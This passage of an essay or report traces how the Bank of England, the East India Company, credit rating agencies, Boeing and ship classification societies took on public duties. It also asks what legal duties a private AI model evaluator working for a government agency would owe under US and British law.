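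This makes little difference for a one-point change in the deficit, but it matters for Broz and Grossman's estimate of the effect of war. Britain was at war in 70 of the 151 years. The deficit averaged 16.8 percent in war years and 6.6 percent across the whole period, a gap of 10.2 points. Raising 0.934 to the power of 10.2 gives 0.497, which they interpret as a 50 percent higher chance of renewal in wartime. But 0.497 is the chance in an average year relative to a war year, so the chance in a war year was about double (1 ÷ 0.497 = 2.01). Even this understates the contrast, because the average includes the war years. Their figures imply an average surplus of about 2.3 percent in peacetime, which would make the chance of renewal about 3.7 times as high in a war year as in a peacetime year.

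They also found that a 1 percent rise in the Bank's share price over the previous year was associated with a 13 percent higher chance of a new charter. They suggest that Parliament took a rising price as a sign that it had sold the monopoly too cheaply. But their chart of average share prices fits this less well, since it shows prices falling before renewals.

Nine events are too few to estimate the size of these effects precisely. When the model includes the change in share price over two years, the effect of one point of deficit rises from 7 percent to 32 percent. A cruder check, counting the renewals that fell in war years, is also inconclusive. Six of the nine did, but random timing would produce six or more about 19 percent of the time. The evidence for the effect of deficits therefore comes from the yearly budget figures and from debates like the one in 1781, in which North linked the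 renewal to the cost of the American war. Broz and Grossman add that their model misses the renewal of 1833, and that renewals after 1800 may have been a different kind of event because the government could by then borrow more easily elsewhere.

The study supports the idea that unforeseen needs lead parties to renegotiate incomplete contracts. But it explains when the two sides bargained and doesn't measure what duties the Bank owed. Its coverage also ends in 1844, just before the main disputes over whether the Bank had to rescue others.

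### How a monopoly made other banks dependent

*The institutional evolution of central banks* (Paniagua Prieto, 2021) describes how the Bank's privileges led to public duties by changing how other banks behaved. Banks in London could not issue notes of their own, so they needed Bank of England notes for customers who wanted currency. The notes were also cheaper to store and move than gold. Banks outside London kept part of their reserves on deposit with London banks, which kept theirs in Bank of England notes and deposits. As a result, the country's gold collected at the Bank of England.

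Suppose a country bank owes its customers £100,000 and keeps £20,000 with a London bank. The London bank keeps £4,000 of that in Bank of England notes, and the Bank holds £800 in gold against those notes. In ordinary times, everyone saves money by holding less idle gold. But if customers ask to withdraw just 1 percent of their deposits in gold, they need £1,000, which is more than the three banks hold together. The other banks then need the Bank to lend them notes that frightened customers will accept, so its lending decisions determine which of them survive.

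War made the Bank's notes even more important. In 1797, after borrowing heavily and fearing a French invasion, the government forbade the Bank to pay out gold for its notes. An ordinary bank that stopped paying would have been bankrupt, but Parliament made the suspension lawful and kept renewing it. Normal payments resumed only in 1821. In 1812 Parliament made the notes legal tender, so creditors had to accept them. Paniagua Prieto argues that these measures led the public to expect the state to support the Bank. Country banks began to treat its notes as backing for their own.

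The Bank of England's privileges made it large and safe, which led others to keep their reserves with it. Its refusal to lend could then ruin firms that had never made a contract with it. This gave governments and bankers a strong reason to insist that it lend, even at its shareholders' expense.

The South Sea Company, founded in 1711, shows that privilege alone did not create a duty to support other firms. Like the Bank, it lent money to the government in return for a monopoly, which covered trade with part of the world. By 1721 the government owed £32.8 million, more than half of its long-term debt, to the Bank, the South Sea Company and the East India Company. But other firms did not keep their reserves with the South Sea Company, and it never acquired a duty like the Bank's to support them. This comparison cannot prove that the Bank's duty arose because other firms depended on it, since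 the two companies differed in many other ways.

### How the Bank came to accept the duty

Vera Smith (1936), in *The Rationale of Central Banking*, notes that people saw the Bank of England as the lender of last resort as early as 1825. A lender of last resort lends to sound banks in a panic when nobody else will. The Bank was slow to accept the role. Its shareholders expected dividends, and the duty would cost them money. The Bank had to hold more gold than its own business needed, though gold earned no interest, and in a panic it had to lend to its competitors.

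Banking crises in 1847, 1857 and 1866 each revived the dispute between those who thought the stability of all banks should come first and the Bank's shareholders and managers. Paniagua Prieto cites the historian David Laidler's view that for most of the century the directors usually either did not understand that the Bank had a special role or would not admit it. Paniagua Prieto dates the Bank's final acceptance of that role to the Baring crisis of 1890, when the merchant bank Baring Brothers nearly failed and the Bank put financial stability ahead of its shareholders' profits.

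The government nationalized the Bank in 1946. The Bank of England's *Governance and funding* gives the Bank's "central importance to the UK's economy" as the reason. By then the Bank had been a quasi-public firm, privately owned but with a public duty, for more than fifty years since the Baring crisis.

Contract theory predicts that a gap in a contract leads to renegotiation and then to a settled expectation. The Bank's history fits this sequence only partly. Its charter did leave a gap, and each crisis made people expect more of the Bank, but the duty did not come from a renegotiation. The charter was last renewed in 1844, and the Bank accepted the duty in 1890 without a new one. The charter bargains had given the Bank privileges that made other banks dependent on it, and that dependence produced the duty. A government that checks only what a contract requires could miss a duty that develops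 this way until a crisis exposes it.

### Would a central bank have emerged anyway?

Economists disagree about whether the Bank needed its privileges to end up in this position. Charles Goodhart (1988), in *The Evolution of Central Banks*, holds that central banks fulfil a "necessary and natural function". Banks that pool their reserves need less gold in total and can settle payments more cheaply, so one bank tends to become the bankers' bank. Goodhart argues that this bank has to stop competing with the others and give up maximizing profit, because it cannot fairly supervise its competitors or decide which of them to rescue. Congdon (2016) similarly argues that a central bank evolves naturally when profit-seeking banks try to economize on cash.

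Paniagua Prieto answers that politics shaped the outcome. In his account, the Bank gradually gained public features through repeated bargains with the government, and neither side foresaw the result. He points out that every charter allowed Parliament to end the arrangement, which would be odd if anyone had meant to create a permanent guardian of the banking system. This is good evidence against deliberate design, but weaker evidence against Goodhart's account, which also describes an unplanned process. Many of the features Paniagua Prieto lists, such as tax exemption and legal tender status, are also privileges rather than duties. He still has to appeal to other banks' dependence on the Bank to explain why it came to owe them anything.

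George Selgin's *The Rationalization of Central Banks* (1993) attacks Goodhart's argument more directly. Selgin says Goodhart understates how far legal restrictions created bankers' banks, including the Bank of England. He also thinks Goodhart exaggerates how often crises would occur under free banking, a system in which competing banks issue notes without a central bank. If Selgin is right on both points, the Bank's rescue role may largely have made up for a weakness that its own monopoly helped cause.

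The two sides agree more than this suggests. Paniagua Prieto accepts that saving on reserves would probably have led to some concentration of reserves even without the state's help. Goodhart (2018), in *The pattern of central bank development*, says that several early central banks began as a way to pay for wars, and that they bought government debt to keep politicians willing to extend their charters. The two sides still disagree about whether reserves would have collected in a *single* bank if the state had not privileged any bank.

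Evidence from countries where no bank had special rights could settle the disagreement between Goodhart and Selgin. Goodhart's account implies that one bank should still end up with most of the reserves and the duty to rescue others, while Selgin's implies that several banks should share both. England can't be used for this test because the Bank had privileges almost from the start. Nor can the early central banks in Broz's survey, since each had some special right from its government.

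Switzerland comes closer to a test. Its constitution barred any monopoly of banknotes, and by 1881 the country had 34 cantonal banks issuing them. According to Broz, these banks repeatedly failed to coordinate in crises, and Parliament then argued for twenty years before agreeing on a central bank in 1905. The need for legislation supports Selgin's account of how reserves become concentrated, but the crises support Goodhart's account of why someone has to manage those reserves. The test is imperfect because local governments backed the cantonal banks. Smith considers Scotland's long period of free banking a success, but Scottish banks worked alongside the privileged Bank of England.

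If legal restrictions had kept reserves in the Bank of England, relaxing them should have let the reserves spread out. Smith describes gold becoming more centralized in the years before 1844, even though the law then allowed more competition. This seems to favor Goodhart, but it could also mean that banks kept to an arrangement they already relied on. The restoration of the legal tender status of the Bank's notes in 1833 also complicates the comparison. Records of where individual banks held their reserves before and after each change in the law would be a better test than the history of the charters.

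### The East India Company gained powers before duties

The East India Company had public powers from the beginning. Its 1600 charter let it make treaties, govern territory, administer justice and wage war, according to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), a working paper from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge. The Company conquered Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 it began taxing 10 million Bengalis, about twice as many people as lived in England. Robert Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had an army of 50,000 men, according to an article in ProMarket that quotes him.

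Parliament imposed closer oversight on the East India Company only after the Company ran out of money. Its finances were in trouble by 1770, and a general banking crisis in 1772 made lenders, especially the Bank of England, unwilling to extend the Company's credit. Leading politicians feared that the Company's collapse would bring down the empire. Parliament rescued it in 1773 and in return introduced a government-appointed Governor-General.

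Later laws took more from the Company, usually against resistance. A bill of 1783 would have replaced its government of India with a council that ministers chose, but the House of Lords rejected it and the ministry fell. A milder law passed the next year with the Company's consent. In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India but left it the trade with China. In 1833 the Company, still a private firm, stopped trading and only administered territory. The British government took over India in 1858, after a major rebellion in 1857, and the Company was dissolved in 1874.

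The delay was partly due to the Company's financial influence over Parliament. Marcuzzi and Terzi write that a parliamentary investigation in the 1690s found the Company guilty of bribery. It had been paying £1,200 a year to prominent members of Parliament and ministers, and nearly a quarter of members held its shares. Putting the Company under the Crown would have cost those members money, and the House voted against it.

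The ProMarket article offers another explanation of why Parliament acted when it did. It uses records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, which indicate that after the conquest of Bengal the Company began to regard its right to rule as its own rather than on loan from the Crown. On this view, Parliament was responding to a rival claim to sovereignty as well as to misrule. The records are strong evidence of how the Company saw itself but weaker evidence of Parliament's motives, because the 1773 law accompanied a financial rescue and would have made sense without any such claim.

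### Why the two histories differed

The people who depended on the Bank of England could make demands of it much more easily than those who depended on the East India Company. Other banks relied on the Bank every day, and many were in London, close to its directors and to Parliament. The people who depended most on the Company were its subjects in Bengal, who had no vote and no say in its charter. The British state also depended on the Company for trade, credit and influence in Asia. The Company therefore owed the duties that Parliament imposed mainly to Parliament, and the people it taxed had little power to enforce any duty owed to them.

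The Bank and the Company differed more in what prompted Parliament to revisit their terms than in how often it did so. The Bank's charter lasted about 17 years on average before Parliament replaced it, and the Company laws of 1773, 1784, 1813, 1833 and 1858 came about 21 years apart. Parliament usually went back to the Bank when the government needed money and the Bank was still doing well, but it turned to serious control of the Company when the Company itself needed money, after much of the damage had been done.

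The state could also see far more of what the Bank did than of what the Company did. Members of Parliament could follow the Bank's share price and dividends, question ministers about its profits, and watch it at work in London. Even so, in 1781 they could not agree how much of its profit came from the charter and how much from good management. The Company was far harder to judge because a voyage to India took about five months, so London had to wait at least ten months for an answer to a question. Officials in India had to make decisions about war and taxes on their own, and a healthy share price would have given Parliament little information about how they governed.

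Marcuzzi and Terzi see a modern parallel in SpaceX, the American rocket company. Its share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from under 10 percent in 2014 to nearly 80 percent in 2025, and they argue that competition with China discourages the US government from restraining it. They acknowledge that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax. SpaceX also owes its position to reusable rockets and demand from its own satellite business rather than a legal monopoly, so the government has no charter to withhold. Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest attaching conditions to public purchasing contracts instead, while the company still needs the government's business. The government and SpaceX could seriously harm each other, as Parliament and the Bank could. In 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the capsule that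 the government relied on to reach the International Space Station.

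## When does the law hold a private firm to public duties?

Bankers and politicians pressed the Bank of England to accept its duty to lend in a crisis, and it did so without a court order. A firm that does not want a new duty can resist much longer if nobody can enforce it. Whether anyone can enforce the duty depends partly on the firm's power.

Judges in the United States and Britain have treated private bodies that advise a government agency differently from those whose decisions are binding, even where their daily work is much the same. For example, an agency might have a private evaluator test AI models before release, and the evaluator might fail one developer's model after making careless errors and refuse to hear the developer's reply. Under an advisory arrangement, the agency would read the evaluator's report and then decide whether to allow the release, whereas under a binding one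 the evaluator's verdict would be final.

### Businesses "affected with a public interest"

English judges long required innkeepers, ferry operators and common carriers (businesses that offer transport to the public at large) to serve anyone who could pay, at a reasonable price. The US Supreme Court built on this tradition in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), when it upheld an Illinois law that capped the price of storing grain in Chicago. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen grain warehouses, through which the harvest of seven or eight western states had to pass on its way east, and agreed on their prices each year. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use unless they give up the business.

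The warehouse owners had no charter or legal monopoly. They were different because, as with the Bank of England, other people had no practical way to avoid them. Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the majority's reasoning would let a legislature control the price of almost anything.

For the next half-century, judges tried to sort businesses that were "affected with a public interest" from those that were not. They put theater ticket agencies outside the category in 1927 and employment agencies in 1928. The Supreme Court gave up the attempt in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, had been convicted of selling milk below the state's minimum price of 9 cents a quart after he charged 18 cents for two quarts and a loaf of bread. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, ruling that there is no closed class of businesses affected with a public interest,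 and that a state may regulate any business for an adequate reason if the rules are not arbitrary or discriminatory.

A legislature could therefore require AI evaluators to treat all developers alike, whether or not any evaluator had a monopoly. But the developer in the example could not win a lawsuit by citing *Munn*, because in both cases a legislature had created the duty and the judges only declined to strike it down.

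Judges originally created the duties of common carriers, but Congress has since written most of them into statutes. The Communications Act of 1934 requires telephone carriers to provide service on reasonable request, forbids unreasonable discrimination between customers, and generally requires a carrier to get the regulator's permission before discontinuing a service. These rules cover two of the five public obligations, even-handed treatment and continuity. They would suit an evaluator if the law required every developer to pass a test that only one or two organizations could run. A duty to test every developer that asks would be easy to enforce, but a duty to test them all equally well would be hard to enforce for the same reason that a contract for "thorough" testing is.

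### The Kingsbury Commitment

AT&T accepted some of its duties in a bargain. The company had been buying independent telephone companies and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines, and in 1909 it gained control of the telegraph company Western Union. In December 1913, with the government threatening an antitrust case, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general, promising that AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, stop acquiring competing telephone companies without regulators' approval, and let independent companies connect their customers to its long-distance network. The government accepted, and AT&T remained by far the largest telephone company.

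The Kingsbury Commitment letter did not grant AT&T a monopoly or require it to serve every household, although historians often describe it as the moment when the company took on public duties in exchange for a tolerated monopoly. AT&T could still buy companies that did not compete with it. Congress did not give regulators the power to exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law until 1921. It was not until 1934 that Congress told the new Federal Communications Commission to make service available to "all the people of the United States" at reasonable charges, a provision quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

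The independent companies gained a right to connect from a letter they had not signed. If AT&T had broken its promise, their main hope would have been that the attorney general would revive his case. AI developers' voluntary pledges to accept outside evaluators have the same weakness, and are weaker still where officials have no lawsuit they could bring.

### When a private firm counts as the state

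The US Constitution restrains governments and mostly leaves private firms alone. A firm has to respect constitutional rights such as free speech and due process only when judges count it as a "state actor". In the US Supreme Court case *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave three ways this can happen: the firm performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, the government compels the firm to take a particular action, or the two act jointly.

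A state-granted monopoly is not enough to bind a private firm to constitutional duties. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), the company cut off the plaintiff's electricity after deciding that she had not paid her bill. She argued that it owed her notice, a hearing and a chance to pay first. The company held a state certificate, had at least a partial monopoly in its area and operated under detailed regulation. She also claimed that Pennsylvania law entitled her to reasonably continuous service. The Supreme Court ruled that the company was still a private actor. A utility can therefore owe continuous service under state law without having a constitutional duty to give its customers a fair hearing.

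*Halleck* concerned a nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run the public-access channels on Manhattan's cable system. The nonprofit broadcast a film by two producers about its alleged neglect of East Harlem, but later suspended them from its services. They sued, claiming it had violated their right to free speech. State rules already required the nonprofit to give out airtime free and first come, first served, almost like a common carrier. The Court decided 5–4 that neither those rules nor the city's choice made the nonprofit a state actor. Kavanaugh argued that if licenses, contracts and monopolies were enough, a large share of private organizations would have to obey the Constitution.

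He stressed that very few functions pass the first test. Running elections and running a company town pass. Supplying electricity, operating nursing homes and providing special education fail, even though governments do all three and the public benefits. The definition of a public function used so far is much wider.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, thought the city had created a public forum and then hired a nonprofit to run it. The Constitution would have barred the city from excluding speakers for their views, and in her opinion the nonprofit took on that duty with the job. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the city had a property right in the channels. Both accepted *West v. Atkins* (1988), which held that a private doctor who treated prisoners under contract was a state actor because the state owed its prisoners medical care and they could not get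 it elsewhere.

An AI evaluator would almost certainly fail the public-function test. In *Halleck*, the Court ruled against the producers partly because private companies had run Manhattan's public-access channels since the channels began in 1971. AI testing is newer than those channels, and private organizations have done much of it from the start.

The Sixth Circuit considered a similar advisory arrangement in *Inner City Contracting LLC v. Charter Township of Northville* (2023). A Michigan township had hired a consulting firm to vet bidders for a hospital demolition. A minority-owned company made the lowest bid, by almost $1 million. The company alleged that the consultant wrongly reported that it had contracting violations and no relevant experience, and that its white-owned rival had relevant experience and no violations. The township followed the consultant's recommendation and hired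 the rival. The court ruled that the consultant was not a state actor, because it only reviewed the bids and made a recommendation, and the township kept the final decision. But the court allowed a claim against the consultant under Section 1981, a federal statute against racial discrimination in contracting that binds private firms as well as governments.

The compulsion test depends on who made the disputed decision. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a state had designed the form on which doctors recorded whether nursing-home patients needed the level of care they were receiving. The doctors still made the judgment, so the state was not responsible for the resulting transfers. By the same reasoning, an agency could write the whole test protocol for AI models without making the evaluator a state actor. If officials ordered the evaluator to fail a particular model, the developer would have a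 much stronger argument that the evaluator was a state actor.

The third test, joint action, requires even closer involvement. A Tennessee school sports association met it in 2001, when most of its members were public schools and public school officials did nearly all its work. An evaluator whose staff worked alongside an agency's inspectors and decided cases with them might meet it too.

### Should AI vendors count as the state?

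*AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) proposes applying the state action doctrine to companies that supply AI systems for government decisions. Its strongest example is MiDAS, a $47 million system that Michigan used to detect fraud among people receiving unemployment benefits. When MiDAS found a discrepancy in someone's records, it sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system automatically found that they had committed fraud. It made more than 22,000 findings of fraud, and 93 percent of them were wrong.

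People whom the system had wrongly accused sued the state, and then three technology companies. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that, if the allegations were true, the companies could count as state actors. One of them, SAS, said it was merely a contractor that had supplied software, but the judge noted that its contract also required it to test the system, fix defects and maintain it. He also dismissed the claims under Michigan product liability and negligence law, which left the Constitution as the only ground for suing the companies. The ruling settled only that the case could go ahead. According to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, an appeal and an agreement between the parties then narrowed the case to a single claim, that the accused had not received due process.

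Crawford and Schultz's proposal covers systems that supply the reasoning behind an official decision. It leaves out general-purpose software, including general-purpose AI. It could apply to a company that built an agency a system for judging benefit claims, but would not apply to a developer that sold the agency ordinary access to a chatbot.

Crawford and Schultz argue that suing the government is not enough, because officials often do not understand what they have bought. They are answering the objection that the government can make the vendor fix the system or find another vendor. In a dispute over software that rated teachers in Houston, no employee of the school district could explain the scores, and the vendor treated its methods as trade secrets. If the vendor is a party to the case, a judge can order it to produce evidence and repair the fault.

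This is a good reason for bringing vendors into court, but it doesn't satisfy the requirement in *Halleck* that a function belong exclusively to government. Vendors would fit best under the exception for duties that the Constitution places on the state, as with the prison doctor. Michigan owed benefit claimants due process, and software took over much of that process. The developer whose model fails a test has a weaker case, because it has a contract and lawyers and can challenge the agency's decision under the advisory arrangement.

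The proposal would also do less for people harmed by a federal contractor. Most of these lawsuits rely on Section 1983, which covers people who act under *state* law. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to let a federal prisoner claim damages under the Constitution from a company that ran a halfway house for the federal prison service. An evaluator working for CAISI would probably have the same protection.

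### Limits on giving power to private bodies

The developer under the binding arrangement can instead argue that the government gave the evaluator too much power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that Congress had given some businesses power over their competitors. In 1940, the Court upheld a replacement law that let boards of producers propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The resulting rule, known as the private nondelegation doctrine, allows a private body to help regulate an industry if a government agency supervises that body.

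The D.C. Circuit applied this rule to FINRA, a private corporation that oversees American stockbrokers, in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024). FINRA had sanctioned the brokerage Alpine in 2022 and later began fast-track proceedings to expel it, which would have barred it from trading. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains that Alpine argued FINRA was either a private body with too much government power or a government body whose officers had not been properly appointed. The court ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. It found that Alpine would probably win on the first argument, at least for expulsions that took effect before such a review. According to Notice & Comment's *DC Circuit Review*, the court ruled narrowly to avoid larger questions about FINRA's authority.

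A developer could use Alpine's argument if federal law banned the sale of uncertified models and let a private evaluator withdraw a certificate with immediate effect. The developer might lose its customers before an agency could review the decision. The simplest remedy would be to suspend the withdrawal until the agency ruled.

The Supreme Court set a lenient standard for supervision in *Consumers' Research*, decided 6–3 in June 2025. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, and a private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, calculates the projections that determine how much they pay. The challengers said that the FCC had in effect let a private company set a tax. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion, quoted in Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025), described the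 company as "broadly subordinate" to the FCC, which kept the power to decide. Under FCC rules, the company's projections took effect if the FCC did nothing for 14 days. The right to overrule a private body can evidently be enough supervision, even if the agency seldom uses it.

Appeals courts had meanwhile disagreed about a private authority that Congress created in 2020 to regulate safety in horse racing. In November 2022, one court struck down the authority's rulemaking power because the Federal Trade Commission could not change its rules. Congress gave the commission that power within six weeks. The same court then accepted the rulemaking but in 2024 rejected the authority's enforcement powers, while two other courts upheld the whole scheme. A few days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their rulings in light of that decision.

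The private nondelegation doctrine requires the government to supervise the private body but gives that body no duty to the people it judges. An agency that keeps the final decision avoids the delegation problem. Under the state action cases, however, keeping that decision also makes judges less likely to treat the agency's evaluator as a state actor, which weakens a developer's constitutional claim against the evaluator.

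State governments must follow their own constitutions, which can be stricter than the federal one. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that charged cotton growers for a campaign against the boll weevil, a crop pest. State laws that license private AI verifiers could face similar challenges.

### The British approach

British judges have been more willing to look at what a private body does. In the 1980s, the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers wrote and applied the City of London's code for company takeovers. It was an unincorporated association with no legal powers, whether from a statute, a charter or a contract with the companies it judged. But a company that defied it could lose access to the stock exchange, and the government had chosen to rely on it instead of passing a law. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), a bidder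 complained that the Panel had wrongly cleared a rival of breaking the code. The Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel's decisions because it performed a public function with public consequences.

Datafin still lost, because the judges found nothing wrong with the Panel's decision. They added that in future cases they would usually let the Panel's decision stand and only give guidance for later ones, since takeovers cannot wait for litigation. Later judges also limited the principle. In 1992 the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club, which controlled British horse racing, because its power over racehorse owners came from their agreement to its rules and was not part of a system of government regulation.

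An evaluator that a developer hires under an ordinary contract looks more like the Jockey Club. If the British government left decisions about releasing AI models to that evaluator rather than to its own regulator, the evaluator would look more like the Panel. A developer could then ask a judge whether the evaluator had acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. Judicial review would not oblige the evaluator to stay in business or publish its results.

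The Human Rights Act 1998 provides another test. Section 6 forbids public authorities to violate rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. It treats anyone with "functions of a public nature" as a public authority, except when the particular act is private. Ministers told Parliament that Railtrack, the company that then owned the railway network, would be a public authority when acting as a safety regulator but not when acting as a property developer. An AI evaluator with legal powers to inspect and approve models would have a role much like Railtrack's role as a safety regulator.

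The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read the section more narrowly in *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007). The council had placed an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease in a private care home and paid most of the cost, and the company that ran the home wanted her to leave. The judges decided by three votes to two that the company was not performing a public function. The majority emphasized that the company was a for-profit business working under contracts, and that the council's legal duty was to arrange care, not to provide it. The dissenting judges gave more weight to the state's responsibility for people who could not look after themselves.

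Parliament reversed the result the next year through the Health and Social Care Act 2008, which provided that care homes perform a public function when they house people under this kind of arrangement with a public authority. The Act left the general test in section 6 unchanged, so the reasoning in *YL* still applies to companies in other fields. Under that reasoning, an evaluator that only sold tests to a ministry would probably count as private.

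### Do courts or legislatures create the duties?

Most of the duties in these cases came from legislatures or agreements. State law set the grain warehouses' prices and required the cable nonprofit to accept all comers, and an act of Parliament bound the care homes. Even the Takeover Panel received statutory powers in 2006. The *Halleck* majority noted that the nonprofit might still be liable for breaking state law or its contracts.

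Judges have gone furthest in requiring private bodies to follow fair procedures. *Datafin* is one example, and American courts have also developed a duty of fairness for private bodies that accredit schools and colleges, since a school that loses its accreditation can lose its students' federal aid. A federal appeals court recognized that duty in *Professional Massage Training Center v. Accreditation Alliance of Career Schools and Colleges* (2015), but deferred to the accreditor's judgment and ruled in its favor. The developer under the binding arrangement could ask a court to extend this duty to evaluators, without having to show that the evaluator was a state actor.

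No similar line of cases would require an evaluator to publish its findings, keep testing at a loss, or put an emergency ahead of a better-paying client. Those duties have to come from a statute or a contract, and a contract may be enforceable only by the parties who signed it. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal government that capped the prices they charged certain clinics. The Supreme Court ruled that a county running such clinics could not sue the manufacturers for overcharging, because enforcement belonged to the government.

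These limits affect the last step of quasi-public drift, in which a practice becomes a settled expectation. If an evaluator that has long investigated AI accidents declines to investigate the next one, a judge is unlikely to order it to do so unless a statute or contract requires the investigation. The agency could still refuse to renew the evaluator's contract.

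## What happened to private firms that inspected, rated or certified for governments?

Judges rarely order a private firm to publish its findings or keep a service running, so legislatures and regulators usually decide whether it must. They have long dealt with certifiers, private firms whose approval a company needs before it can sell a product, sail a ship or issue a bond on good terms. Certifiers are usually paid by the companies they judge, and one of them, Boeing, approved parts of its own aircraft.

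### Credit ratings that became part of the rules

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, let brokers hold less capital against bonds that a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" had rated highly. The SEC did not define the phrase. It accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, and added only four more firms over the next 25 years. Mergers reduced the number to three again by the end of 2000. Other regulators used the same category in their own rules, so many investors needed the agencies' ratings whether or not they trusted them.

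The SEC recognized credit rating agencies but imposed almost no duties on them. It set no requirements for accuracy, methods or conflicts of interest, even though by the 1970s the agencies had begun to charge borrowers instead of investors. When investors lost money and sued, the agencies argued that the First Amendment protects ratings as opinions, much like newspaper editorials, and American judges often agreed. An SEC rule from the early 1980s also exempted the agencies from the liability that accountants face for errors in the documents used to sell securities.

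The credit rating agencies still rated the energy company Enron as a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy in December 2001. Congress responded in 2006 by letting the SEC inspect the agencies, but it barred the SEC from regulating their methods. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

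The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rejected the idea that ratings are mere opinions, calling them "fundamentally commercial". It required annual SEC inspections and more disclosure, and repealed rating agencies' exemption from liability. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings in offering documents. SEC rules required those quotations for many asset-backed securities, so the market for new issues froze. The SEC's staff quickly promised not to enforce the requirement, at first for six months and then indefinitely. In this case the firms, rather than the state, engaged in hold-up, escaping the new liability by withholding consent that the market needed.

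The other duties lasted, and the opinion defense weakened somewhat. When the Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, the company argued that its promises of independence were "puffery" on which no reasonable investor would rely. The judge disagreed, and S&P settled with the federal government and the states for $1.375 billion in 2015. Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, an attempt to take away the rating agencies' privilege rather than add to their duties. The three largest rating agencies still issue about 95 percent of the ratings from recognized agencies.

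### Boeing's power to approve its own designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve some designs on its behalf, because it could not afford to hire enough engineers to do everything itself. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

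Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA engineers who had reviewed the earlier version did not learn the full extent of the change. FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model, and Boeing had presented the software as a modification of an older system. Two MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

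The gap in the guidance contributed to the failure, but Boeing also breached its existing duty to be honest with its regulator. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with those employees face penalties. Boeing's conduct prompted the Act, but it also covers other manufacturers with similar authority.

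The results have been mixed. In February 2024 an expert group created by the Act reported that Boeing had made these employees more independent, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. In January 2024 a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had left out four bolts. That was a manufacturing fault, so it is weak evidence of whether the design reforms worked. Congress had softened one part of the Act in 2022 by waiving a deadline on cockpit alerts for two versions of the MAX. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years and let it resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, a job the FAA had taken over in 2019.

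*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine systems of auditing to draw lessons for AI. In its scheme, internal auditors such as Boeing's know the product and have ready access to it, but serve private interests. It also lists aviation among the industries in which public bodies are heavily involved. The figures for the MAX suggest that this measure can mislead, because an agency may keep formal responsibility while company employees do most of the work.

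### Who was the ship inspector working for?

Classification societies began in the eighteenth century by telling insurers whether ships were sound. Governments later authorized them to issue the safety certificates that international conventions require, so a ship can hardly trade without these certificates. The shipowner usually picks and pays the society. Government authorizations often left unclear how far a society had to answer to outsiders for a poor inspection.

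The 24-year-old tanker *Erika* sank on 12 December 1999, and UNEP, the United Nations environment agency, records that its fuel oil polluted the coast of Brittany. The ship's owner had left maintenance, inspections and certificates to a management company, according to the CMI Database of maritime cases, and the Italian classification society RINA had classed the ship. The marine insurer ITIC reports that experts concluded RINA should have detected the severe corrosion in its 1999 surveys.

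French judges held RINA liable under criminal and civil law. The IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of oil spills, record that France's highest court upheld most of the earlier rulings in 2012. RINA paid €35.8 million, about 7 percent of the damages, which ITIC puts at roughly €500 million.

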